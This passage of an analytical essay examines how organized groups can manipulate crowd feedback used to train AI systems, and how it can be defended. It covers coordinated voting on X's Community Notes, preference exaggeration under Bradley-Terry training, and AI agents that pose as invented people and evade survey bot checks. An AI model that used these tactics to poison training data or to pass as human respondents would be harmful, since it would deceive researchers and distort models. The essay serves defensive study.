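The check also can't restore a note that a group has voted down, because it can only stop notes from appearing. The same is true of the minimum number of votes from each side, the recheck without the most active raters and the waiting period, which all keep doubtful notes off the site. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of votes could also bring many displayed notes below 0.40 in the core model. Apart from detecting linked accounts, X's main protection against this is a slightly lower threshold for notes already on display, which in some cases stay up unless they fall below 0.39.

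### Giving careful raters more weight

Another remedy would change how much each vote counts. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the core model gives every rater equal influence over a note's score after adjusting for viewpoint. They replace i_n in the formula with ρ_u · i_n, where ρ_u measures how closely a rater's past ratings have followed the quality of notes, beyond what their viewpoint would predict. Each rater's ρ_u starts at 1 and falls if their votes carry little information.

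Goyal and colleagues show that weighting raters only by how well the model predicts their votes gives extremists more power, because the most predictable raters are often committed partisans.

Researchers tested a method of weighting raters on 45 million Community Notes ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. When they replaced the ratings of thousands of active users with partisan, random or automatic "helpful" votes, the average weight of those users fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, while that of honest users stayed at 1 or above. The method did less well against attackers who had previously behaved normally. In a test where 100 groups of established raters each voted down good notes from the other side, the new weights reduced the resulting shift in scores by 8% for groups of ten, 39% for groups of 40 and 31% for groups of 80.

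Reputation is therefore better at catching people who always cheat than people who cheat occasionally. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could rate honestly for a long time, then use the influence they gained on a few targets. A large enough group could also shift the quality scores used to judge everyone else.

Their data also show that a useful record takes many ratings to build. They split each person's ratings into two random halves and estimated quality tracking separately from each half. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings and 0.89 for people with 500 or more, who made up only 5% of raters with at least 20 ratings.

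### What organized groups have done on X

The attacks that outsiders have documented on X aimed to remove notes rather than promote them. Indicator identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to protect Conservative Party politicians from fact-checks. This may have been the first case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. The five voted down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the party. They also often posted their own notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election.

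Notes on these tweets lost their helpful status more often than usual. Indicator takes this as a sign that even a small group can be effective, although some of the group's objections were correct and some of the notes it targeted kept their helpful status. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts.

The evidence does not show how many notes would have disappeared anyway. Election posts by a prime minister attract many opponents and defenders, and honest Conservative voters may have disliked the same notes. But the core model makes the claim plausible. For example, a note with 70 ratings, half from each side, might have a score of 0.42. Five extra "not helpful" votes, all from one side, would lower it to about 0.38, which is below even the lower threshold for notes already on display. The same five votes would leave a note with unanimous support well above the threshold.

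The Telegram appeals that CJR documented were also aimed at removal. These cases can't show how common such attacks are, because investigators find only groups that leave traces, such as repeated wording or a public post.

In simulations by Truong and colleagues, coordinated voting cut the share of targeted notes that the algorithm displayed from about 20% to 1%, while the share for other notes held steady. A platform could therefore also watch for a sudden drop in the share of one side's notes that are displayed. But it would need a separate way to judge which side each note was on, because heavy manipulation also distorts the algorithm's estimates of each note's side.

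### What each layer needs

The layers of defense require different things of the crowd, and a developer copying them for AI training would have to meet the same requirements.

| Layer | What it needs to work |
|---|---|
| Viewpoint term | Raters on both sides, with enough past ratings of the same items to place them |
| Reliability filter | At least ten ratings a person, outcomes to compare them with, and a mostly honest crowd |
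| Correlated-rater detection | Accounts that vote together repeatedly |
| Minimum support from both sides | Viewpoint estimates that attackers have not faked |
| Recheck on requested ratings | Control over whom to ask, and a pool much larger than the attacker's set of accounts |

The viewpoint term is the main defense against an open faction that tries to push its own notes through. It does little to stop that faction from blocking other notes, or to counter accounts with false histories. It is also weak against newcomers because, as Goyal and colleagues explain, the algorithm places raters with few ratings near the middle of the viewpoint scale and so treats them as neutral.

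The reliability filter added little in the simulations by Truong and colleagues, which weakens the case for protecting AI training mainly with scores for past agreement. Rechecking requested ratings seems stronger in theory and relies less on each person's record, though it still uses the viewpoint estimates. Correlated-rater detection best suits a group that repeatedly manipulates ratings in either direction, but neither Truong and colleagues nor Selvam and colleagues measured how many such groups it catches.

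## Whether reputation works when people are asked only once

Reputation deters misconduct on a platform when contributors expect to take part again, and it helps the platform use their past behavior to decide whose ratings to trust. Someone who takes part only once has no past record and no future participation at stake, though a developer can sometimes create a substitute.

### What a contributor has to lose

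A short calculation shows how quickly deterrence weakens. Suppose good standing is worth v to a contributor in each round of rating, whether as pay, access or influence. Let d be how much the contributor values the next round compared with this one. This is below 1 mainly because contributors may not come back. If 5% drop out after each round, d is at most 0.95.

An attack brings a gain of g now. With probability p, the developer detects it k rounds later and permanently removes the attacker's standing. The attacker then loses v in round k and in every round after it, which is worth

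v·d^k + v·d^(k+1) + v·d^(k+2) + … = v·d^k / (1 − d)

Because detection is uncertain, the expected loss is p times that amount. Reputation therefore deters the attack only if

g ≤ p · v · d^k / (1 − d)

The table sets v to 1, so the gains are multiples of what standing is worth per round.

| Situation | d | k | p | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people return, and detection is quick and certain | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
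| Most people return, but detection takes ten rounds | 0.95 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Detection takes ten rounds and works one time in five | 0.95 | 10 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Half of people return, and detection is quick and certain | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody returns | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is one-off aggregation. Because people are asked only once, cheats have no future standing to lose, even if standing would have been valuable to them and the developer reliably catches them.

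Delay weakens the deterrent more when people leave quickly. If only half return each round, waiting ten rounds cuts the limit from 1 to 0.002. If a round is a week, ten rounds is about the gap between OpenAI's major GPT-4o updates, so a developer that notices an attack only after a release loses over a third of its deterrent even with loyal contributors. Checking ratings as they arrive avoids most of that loss, and this is fairly easy because data vendors deliver ratings in weekly batches.

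The value of standing, v, also varies. Paid annotators can lose wages, but they know when their six-week contract ends. If cheating is caught a week later, an annotator loses five weeks' pay for cheating in the first week and nothing for cheating in the last. The vendor has more to lose, since it presumably wants another contract. Chatbot users get nothing for tapping a thumbs-up, so for most of them v is close to zero. It is higher for a group that wants to keep influencing the model, but that group can also replace the accounts it loses.

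That possibility puts a ceiling on deterrence. If a fresh account with the same standing costs F, an attacker who gets caught never loses more than F, and the condition becomes

g ≤ p · d^k · min(v / (1 − d), F)

With v at 1 and d at 0.95, standing is worth 20 when the developer removes it. If a replacement costs 3, the largest gain that quick and certain detection can deter falls from 19 to 2.85. On X, where ten prepared accounts cost around $230, the threat of losing one can't deter an attack that gains its owner more than about $23.

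### Why cheap accounts make newcomers pay

A platform can raise F by treating newcomers badly, which makes starting again unpleasant. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much this harms honest people. In their model, members of a site meet in random pairs, and each member either cooperates or cheats. Both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim gets −1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the members, so 1 − α corresponds to d. Members don't know in advance when they will leave, so the model doesn't have the last-week problem that annotation contracts have.

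Cooperation is easy to sustain when people can't change their names. Members cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round, and that threat deters people from breaking them. But if people can freely take new names, a cheat can come back the next day as a newcomer. Everyone could respond by refusing to cooperate as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or vandal would end cooperation across the whole site.

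What does work is for established members to cheat newcomers some of the time, and for newcomers to put up with it. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. It deters established members from cheating one another because they would have to pay the dues again under a new name. The average payoff per round is then

1 − α / (2 − α)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. They proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. Distrust of newcomers is therefore a cost of cheap accounts that clever rules can't remove.

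The average payoff stays high when few people leave. It is 0.97 when 5% leave each round and 0.89 when 20% leave. But the dues must rise with turnover, because people who expect to leave soon care less about facing them again. When mistakes are rare, established members have to cheat newcomers with probability 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)), where α is the share of people who leave each round. This probability is 54% if 5% leave and 69% if 20% leave. It reaches 100% when about 38% leave, and beyond that point one round of dues can't deter cheating. If everyone leaves after one round, cheating is always the better choice.

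For a developer, imposing dues on newcomers would mean giving less weight to ratings from new accounts. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose users rate answers month after month, but not for a dataset whose raters are all new.

An entry fee can replace dues, but it excludes people. In Friedman and Resnick's example, 10% of members leave each round, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. A member can expect to earn at most 10 before leaving, but the fee would have to be about 111 to stop rich members from cheating and paying it again. No poor member would pay that. A developer that wants to know what the public values would have particular reason to avoid such a fee.

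They also consider a bond, which a member forfeits if an authority finds misconduct. Unlike reputation, a bond works for people who take part only once. A developer could hold back $50 of a participant's payment until it had checked the answers. If it caught one cheat in five, the bond would deter cheating for gains of up to $10. The difficulty is deciding what counts as cheating. A developer can show that someone clicked at random, but it would struggle to prove that someone's stated values were insincere.

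Their preferred solution is a pseudonym that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Cheats then can't start again under a new pseudonym, and honest people stay anonymous. This raises F, but a one-time participant still has no later work that a bad reputation could affect. That would change if many collections shared the same pseudonyms, because misconduct in one could then count against a person in the others. A recruitment company that supplies participants to several developers is well placed to keep such a record.

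### Letting people earn influence

Deterrence matters less if untrustworthy contributors have little influence to begin with. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a way to guarantee this for recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. Their method, the influence limiter, works like a credit account:

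1. The system predicts how much a user will like an item.
2. Another person rates the item, and the prediction changes.
3. The user tries the item and rates it. The system can now calculate whether the other person's rating made its prediction better or worse, and by how much.
4. The system adds the improvement to that person's credit or subtracts the damage.

Before each new rating, the system limits the rater's influence so that

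largest possible damage on this item = c/n + net improvement on earlier items

Suppose the designer wants to withstand n fake accounts and will accept total damage of c. A new account can do at most c/n of damage, and an account that has done good can later do at most that much damage plus c/n. An attacker with n accounts therefore can't do more than c of net damage, however the accounts behave and however few honest raters there are.

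If the largest possible error on an item is 1, c is 1 and n is 100, a new rater can make a prediction worse by at most 0.01. If each rating helps by as much as it could have hurt, the rater's credit doubles every time and passes 1 after seven ratings. If the system must withstand 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, the rater needs 14 ratings. Real raters would need far more, because most ratings help only a little and some mislead.

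The limiter partly protects against accounts that build a record in order to misuse it, since they have to do nearly as much good as harm. But it counts all items equally, so a group could gain credit on thousands of unimportant items and use it to manipulate the few it cares about. The limiter also measures only a rating's immediate effect, not how the rating distorts later predictions. Resnick and Sami leave that problem for future work.

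Resnick and Sami proved that any system with this guarantee must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows with the logarithm of n/c. This is because a well-informed rater looks much like a random guesser until many ratings are in, a problem that also appeared in the Community Notes data. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, the system has to ignore every rater.

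The third step is the hardest to reproduce in AI training. A recommender learns the outcome when the user tries the item. When someone rates a chatbot's answer, there may be no later event that shows whether the rating was right, and in that case the rater's credit never changes. Even if the developer eventually found out, a person who took part once would have no later rating to use the credit on, so everyone would stay at the starting limit of c/n.

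A developer could score raters by how often they agree with the crowd's final verdict, as X does, but X's filter stops catching attackers once they change enough of those verdicts.

A design made specifically for language models also needs repeated rounds. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) assume that people may misreport their preferences to pull a model toward them. They adjust each person's weight from round to round so that honest reporting is in that person's interest. The total loss from failing to follow the most accurate person grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, with plain averaging, but only roughly with the square root of T under their rule. That is a large improvement over 100 rounds, but because the result describes how losses grow over time, it guarantees nothing when there is only one round.

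### Estimating quality from a single batch

Defenders of reputation systems can reply that few real collections of feedback ask people only once. Most participants in OpenAI's exercise on values came back for a second round, and paid annotators rate for weeks. Even when someone never returns, the developer may be able to judge their quality if they gave dozens of ratings in one sitting.

Developers can check how careful an annotator is by slipping in test questions or asking the same thing twice, but this is difficult with ordinary chatbot users, who choose their own questions. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) instead show the user two answers written by different models, one of which is known to be better on average. Careful users should pick the better model's answers more often, while careless users should pick each model's answers about equally often.

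Let μ be how often a careful person prefers the stronger model, and let η be the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who always pays attention. Then

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

For one pair of models that Cai and Li tested, μ was 0.74. Over 50 comparisons, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times. A user with an η of 0.2 would pick it about 27 times. Chance typically moves these counts by three or four, so 50 comparisons separate the two kinds of user fairly well.

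One comparison is not enough to tell whether a user is attentive. If 80% of users are almost fully attentive and the rest have an η of 0.2, seeing a user pick the stronger model once raises the probability that they are attentive from 80% to only 84%. Seeing them pick the weaker one lowers it to 70%, so a developer who dropped everyone who picked the weaker model would mostly be dropping attentive users.

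The developer can make these estimates without reading the questions or answers, but it needs μ. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of examples to get it. An algorithm then alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users, until the estimates settle. The developer trains only on the users who rank high enough.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, and filtered out the least attentive fifth. In four tests, the trained model beat the original on 58% to 67% of answers without the filter and 64% to 73% with it, although in one test the gain was only one percentage point. When both answers came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and the filter didn't help. The simulated users followed a reward model when they paid attention and chose at random when they didn't, so the tests can't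 show how well the method describes real people.

It also can't show how the method would handle an attack, because η describes carelessness, not hostility. An attacker could judge 45 of 50 comparisons honestly and favor answers with a particular slant in the other five. If the slant were unrelated to which model wrote the answer, the attacker would pick the stronger model about 36 times instead of 37, a difference too small for anyone to detect.

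Another approach compares annotators with one another. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies a statistical technique from 1979 to MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons judged by 227 annotators. The technique estimates the right answer to each comparison, measures how often each annotator gave that answer, re-estimates the answers with more weight on accurate annotators, and repeats. A small model trained on the resulting labels, with less weight on comparisons that divided reliable annotators, won 46.6% of contests on a benchmark of difficult requests, up from 43.7% with ordinary training.

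Most annotators had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. A few scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that most of these had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate. People who contribute briefly can therefore look like bad raters because the developer has little data on them.

The team also tried HelpSteer2, a dataset that doesn't identify its annotators. They treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were one person, and training on the new labels still generally helped. They take this as a sign that the positions capture real differences between raters. It may also mean that much of the benefit comes from handling disagreement better rather than from knowing whom to trust. That would be good news for a developer who has unlinked ratings from users, but it would weaken the case for reputation.

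### Judging the judges

Methods that compare people with one another need an honest majority. In a simulation, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, found that the 1979 technique broke down once more than half of the evaluators were biased. It then treated the biased evaluators as reliable because they agreed with one another.

Ghasemi and Crowley instead compare evaluators with occasional trusted checks, such as a fixed safety rule. All evaluators start with equal weight. After each check, the system updates the weight w of an evaluator who gave score y when the trusted score was z:

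new w = w · exp(−η · |y − z|)

In this formula, η sets how fast trust changes, and the system rescales the weights to add up to 1. An evaluator whose score is far from the trusted score loses weight quickly, no matter how many others gave the same wrong score.

How much this rule reduces biased evaluators' influence depends on how many times they are checked. Suppose 80% of evaluators are biased, η is 0.5, and the biased evaluators miss the trusted score by one point more than the honest ones on each check. Their combined weight falls from 80% to 71% after one check, 25% after five and 3% after ten. In simulations where 80% of evaluators were biased, a learning system using this rule recovered the correct behavior, while systems that used the average score failed.

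The checks serve the same purpose in Ghasemi and Crowley's work as the user's later rating does in the influence limiter. A developer could fit all of them into one session. Ten questions with known answers, mixed in with the others, would give a one-time participant a short but useful record. This approach suits paid annotators better than chatbot users, who write their own questions.

The simulations were simple, though, and involved no language models. In one, a character had to cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping in lava. Biased evaluators praised a worthless detour to collect candy and played down the danger of the lava. The trusted check was a rule about lava, so it exposed them. An evaluator who told the truth about lava and lied only about candy would probably have kept its influence. Similarly, an organized group could answer every factual test question correctly and still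 slant its ratings on the subject it cared about.

Ghasemi and Crowley consider evaluators who adapt to the checks, and prove that evaluators lose influence if their bias is more than twice the typical error of the checks. Attackers can therefore keep their influence only by limiting how much they lie. But the proof assumes that the checks are right on average about whatever the evaluators are judging. A developer can write such checks for safety rules and facts, but not for contested values, which have no agreed answer to check against. Contested values are also the subjects on which developers most often consult the public only once.

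### How a filter changes the result

On such subjects, a filter that removes unreliable people can also change what the crowd appears to believe. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to each rate the same 150 requests to an AI system for harm, from 0 (completely harmless) to 100. They deliberately included many borderline requests. Part of the disagreement depended on who the raters were. For example, people with more experience of abuse online gave higher ratings, while more educated people gave lower ones.

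In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used these ratings to study what happens if a developer drops inconsistent raters. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation expected in a random group of that person's ratings. A low ratio means the person treats requests on the same theme alike.

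The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and labeled it harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the label for 18.6% of requests.

That figure appears to combine two comparisons. The detailed results list 17 flipped labels when only consistent raters voted and 11 when only inconsistent raters did, which together are about 18.6% of 150. Dropping the inconsistent raters alone would then flip about 11%. Some of those flips are also unsurprising because the dataset is full of borderline requests, where any change of raters can change the result of a vote.

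Even 11% is a lot for a step that looks like routine cleaning. The filter favored people who saw more harm, so a model trained on the filtered labels would probably refuse more requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't anticipate the shift from the traits of the people removed.

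The measure itself may explain part of the shift. Someone who rates every request about self-harm at 95 gets a low ratio and counts as consistent, while someone who rates a worried parent's question differently from a dangerous one gets a higher ratio, even though they may be judging more carefully.

An organized group could exploit this by giving its members a simple instruction, such as to rate everything on one subject as harmful. Members who followed it would look more consistent than honest people who think about each case. They would also agree with one another, which helps them under methods like the one Huang and colleagues used. Captured feedback is likely to have both traits, so both kinds of filter can favor it.

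Huang and colleagues' method raises a related problem because they assume that each comparison has one underlying preference that the annotators are trying to report. Under that assumption, the method increased the share of MultiPref comparisons labeled as ties from 12% to 29%, and it drops ties before training. Dropping the additional ties, about one comparison in six, is sensible if the annotators were confused, but if they held different values, the method removed those comparisons because people disagreed about them.

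Honest people are also inconsistent, so short records are hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When people rated two requests with essentially the same meaning, 17% of the time their scores differed by more than 30 points. A filter strict enough to catch attackers will catch honest people too, which weakens deterrence. If honest contributors have a 5% chance of wrongly losing their standing in each round, good behavior is worth less to them. The largest gain from cheating that quick and certain detection can deter then falls from 19 to about 10.

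Asking people the same question twice tests consistency more directly than comparing their ratings within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated questions per person, or 5% to 8% of the person's work, which implies about 190 to 400 ratings each. In OpenAI's exercise on values, nobody saw more than 20 prompts, so even repeating every prompt would barely have met the minimum number of repeats.

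## Defenses that need no history: choosing who is asked and how answers are combined

A developer that hears from each person only once learns too little to identify an organized group. But it still chooses whom to ask and how to combine their answers, and both choices can limit such a group's influence from the start.

### Inviting people at random

Suppose an attacker holds 10,000 of the 10 million accounts that a developer could survey. If the developer picks 1,000 accounts at random and they all respond, one will belong to the attacker on average, and the chance that five or more will is about 1 in 270. If the developer posts an open call instead, all 10,000 of the attacker's accounts can respond. If they do, and 5,000 honest volunteers also respond, the attacker will supply two-thirds of the responses.

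Random invitation works less well when honest people ignore it, because an attacker's accounts will presumably always accept. If a is the attacker's share of the pool and r is the response rate among honest people, the attacker's share of the responses is

a / (a + r · (1 − a))

In this example the attacker controls 0.1% of the accounts asked (a = 0.001), so it supplies 0.1% of responses if everyone replies. Its share rises to 1% if only one honest person in ten replies, and to nearly 5% if only one in fifty does. A developer can keep that share down by paying people to take part. It can also sample only from accounts that existed before it announced the survey, so that the attacker can't open more to improve the odds. X does something similar when it rechecks a note's score using ratings it asked for.

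Open recruitment can fail quickly. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (Gurr, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian survey that offered a $20 gift card to people who completed three rounds. The team expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and most of the responses looked AI-generated. Some suspect responses came from local internet addresses and gave correct local postcodes. Two researchers had to read and classify every response, and a third settled their disagreements. For later rounds, the team sent each participant a personal link. Whoever was responsible probably wanted gift cards, but a group that wanted to influence the results could have got in the same way.

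How easily an attacker can join the list the developer samples from also matters. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, considers surveys with open enrollment the most exposed and thinks those drawing on random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune. *Public opinion trends in American society* likewise describes the threat from AI as much greater when it can opt into a sample than when researchers choose the participants in advance. A chatbot developer has a list of accounts, not addresses, so it would need outside help to sample by phone number or address.

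### Whom Anthropic and OpenAI asked

In an early attempt to train a model on public input, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans draft a collective constitution, and Anthropic then trained a model on it (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2023). The research paper of the same name, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), explains that models tend to reflect the values of a limited slice of society. The project therefore aimed to represent the public, not to keep attackers out. The two aims call for similar recruitment, though, because an organized group's share of a sample that mirrors the public is no larger than its share of the public itself.

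About a third of the participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise on values lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria introduced selection bias. It describes no checks for bots or duplicate accounts, although it or a recruitment company may have run some.

Other parts of the design would have made capture harder. OpenAI chose the prompts, so a group couldn't steer the exercise toward its favorite subject. The researchers looked for preferences shared across the crowd. Internal reviewers also weighed each proposed change against risks that participants hadn't considered, such as large-scale political persuasion. This review can stop a captured result, but it gives the company's staff the last word.

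### AI systems that answer surveys

Even a random draw can't guarantee that a human answers the questions. Westwood built an AI agent that completes whole surveys as an invented person with a consistent age, income, home state and level of education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Researchers also try to expose machines with tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people, such as reciting the Constitution, but the agent declined nearly all of them. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential race, each with about 1,600 respondents, and found that 10 to 52 such agents per poll would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

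That study showed what an agent could do but didn't measure how many were taking surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough count so far in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on several kinds of AI agent and on 211 people who took a survey in person, and kept the five that people rarely failed but ordinary agents often did. The most effective one used typing patterns. They then ran the survey on seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some of those who failed online may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

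The tests caught every agent that ran without human help on an enhanced version of Westwood's instructions, but they never caught an agent whose designer knew the tests and could practice on them. Zhang and colleagues consider that agent too slow and expensive to be a threat, because it took 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid participants $1.

That reassurance applies to people who cheat for money. Fifty responses would cost a little over $300, which is not much for a group that wants to influence a chatbot. The group would still need 50 accounts that the platform accepted. It would also have to learn the tests in advance, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests often.

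Getting accounts accepted may be the harder part. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing a single survey's checks is much easier than staying on a panel. Companies such as Prolific keep a lasting identity for each participant, track behavior across surveys and look for groups of accounts that act alike. One co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. But the argument is plausible, and Zhang and colleagues also found that platforms with low failure rates had enrollment procedures that would make it hard to launch many agents.

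A study funded by Prolific supports the same conclusion. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The participants had high approval ratings from earlier work. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detection tool.

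If panels do keep agents out this way, the defense still depends on history, because it relies on the recruitment company's records. The developer has to trust what the company says about them.

Verified people can also pass their questions to a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This can distort a survey about values even if nobody organized it. If many participants consult the same few chatbots, a developer may end up training its model on answers generated by existing models.

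### Averages and medians

How a developer combines the answers determines how far a small group can move the result. Suppose 1,000 people rate how cautious a chatbot should be from 0 to 100. The honest answers follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the attackers all answer 100.

| Attackers among the 1,000 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5 | 50.7 |
| 200 | 60.0 | 53.2 |
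| 400 | 70.0 | 59.7 |

The median moves less because it depends only on how many answers fall on each side of it, so an answer of 100 has the same effect as an answer of 55.

This also makes the median a strategyproof rule for a single number. Someone who wants a result of 60 when the median is 50 gains nothing by answering 100, because 60 is already above the median. An answer below 50 could only push the result the wrong way. Under the mean, the same person would do better to answer 100. The proof assumes people want the result as close as possible to their own ideal.

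The median does much worse when opinion is split. If 475 honest people answer 20, another 475 answer 80 and 50 attackers answer 100, the median is 80, while the mean rises only from 50 to 52.5. One attacker would have been enough to move the median to 80, because the two honest groups are tied. If 570 honest people had answered 20 and 380 had answered 80, it would have taken more than 190 attackers. The median is therefore safe when most people roughly agree or one side is clearly larger, but closely divided questions are among those a developer has most reason to ask the public about.

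The median also ignores how strongly people feel. OpenAI asked participants to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, where the size of the number showed how much they cared. If 60% of people rate a criterion 1 and 40% rate it −10, the median is 1 and the mean is −3.4. A developer who wants to protect the minority would prefer the mean, but using the mean gives everyone a reason to answer −10 or 10.

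Neither rule protects against extra accounts. A strategyproof rule removes the benefit of lying about what you want, but an attacker who sincerely wants 100 and holds 50 accounts doesn't need to lie, so the choice of participants has to come first.

### Why preference training rewards exaggeration

People can exaggerate their preferences in comparisons as well as in ratings, even though they only pick one answer or the other, because the usual training method estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. Someone who mildly prefers short answers might pick the shorter one 73% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a gap of 1.0 between the scores. If that person picked it 95% of the time instead, the gap would be 2.9.

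People can also gain by lying about an answer that has no chance of winning. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove that a model trained only to maximize a Bradley-Terry reward chooses the winner of a Borda count. Suppose 52 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 48 rank them B, A, C. An answer gets one point each time someone ranks it above another answer, so A wins by 152 points to 148. If five of B's supporters falsely rank A below C, A drops to 147 and B wins. They run no risk of electing C because it is still far behind.

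The same trick works against methods that estimate each person's preferences separately and then maximize the total. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people. With invented labels, one person cares only about warmth and the other only about detail. Answer A has some of each, and answer B is warmer but has no detail.

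| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Person who wants warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Person who wants detail | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, the developer picks A. But the first person can pretend to dislike detail as much as they like warmth. A then appears to be worth 0 to them, its total falls to 0.5, and B wins. The person who lied gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single person who lies this way can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad, however many others are honest.

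A more optimistic result comes from *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which proves that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same effect on people's welfare as one that answers each question by picking a rater at random and copying that person's choice. Raters who pick the answer they prefer are already giving it their full support, so they can't exaggerate. A rater who prefers A but picks C would get C more often in place of A.

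The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different uses of the reward. In the Borda case, the model always gives the top-scoring answer, so a small change in the votes can switch every reply. In the optimistic case, its replies vary in proportion to the votes. Real chatbots probably fall in between, because the standard training objective penalizes them for moving too far from the starting model.

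Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that a fixed list of features captures what people care about, that raters make no mistakes, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the raters judged. They point out that whoever chooses the raters also decides how much each view counts. An attacker with 5% of the accounts, spread evenly over the questions, would decide about 5% of the model's choices without misreporting anything.

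### What a strategyproof rule costs

A developer could insist on a strategyproof rule, one that never rewards lying, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, the resulting model may give them only 1/k of the total benefit that the best model would. Their proof treats training as an election and uses a classic voting theorem, which shows that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or choose between two options fixed in advance.

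Suppose the rule always follows one person out of ten. That person likes A slightly more than B, while the other nine want B and get nothing from A. The rule picks A, which gives the group a total value of 1, although B would have given it nearly 10. If the two options were fixed in advance, both might be worthless to everyone.

Choosing the decider at random avoids the first problem but creates another. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random choice can do arbitrarily badly when a few people care a lot about something and most others lean slightly the other way. They also tested it on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and chatbot answers, and it lost only a limited part of the possible benefit. The worst cases may therefore be rare, but a developer can't count on that if the people answering want to create them.

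Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that permits a small gain from lying:

1. Estimate from each person's comparisons how much weight that person gives to each feature of an answer.
2. Work out how uncertain each estimate is.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across people.
4. Choose the model that does best if the true medians are as unfavorable as the uncertainty allows.

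With d features and n comparisons per person, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in line with √(d/n). Four times as many comparisons would halve it. The loss compared with the best possible model is at most about

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. The first part is the price of using medians instead of averages, and it falls as more people take part. The second comes from errors in the individual estimates, and it rises.

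The second part is a serious problem for a single survey. OpenAI's participants ranked four answers to each of at most 20 prompts, which gives up to 120 comparisons per person. With 1,000 people and ten features, the first part is 0.1 and the second is 289, so the formula guarantees nothing useful. Bringing the second part down to 0.1 would take a billion comparisons per person. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the method might do far better in practice, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments.

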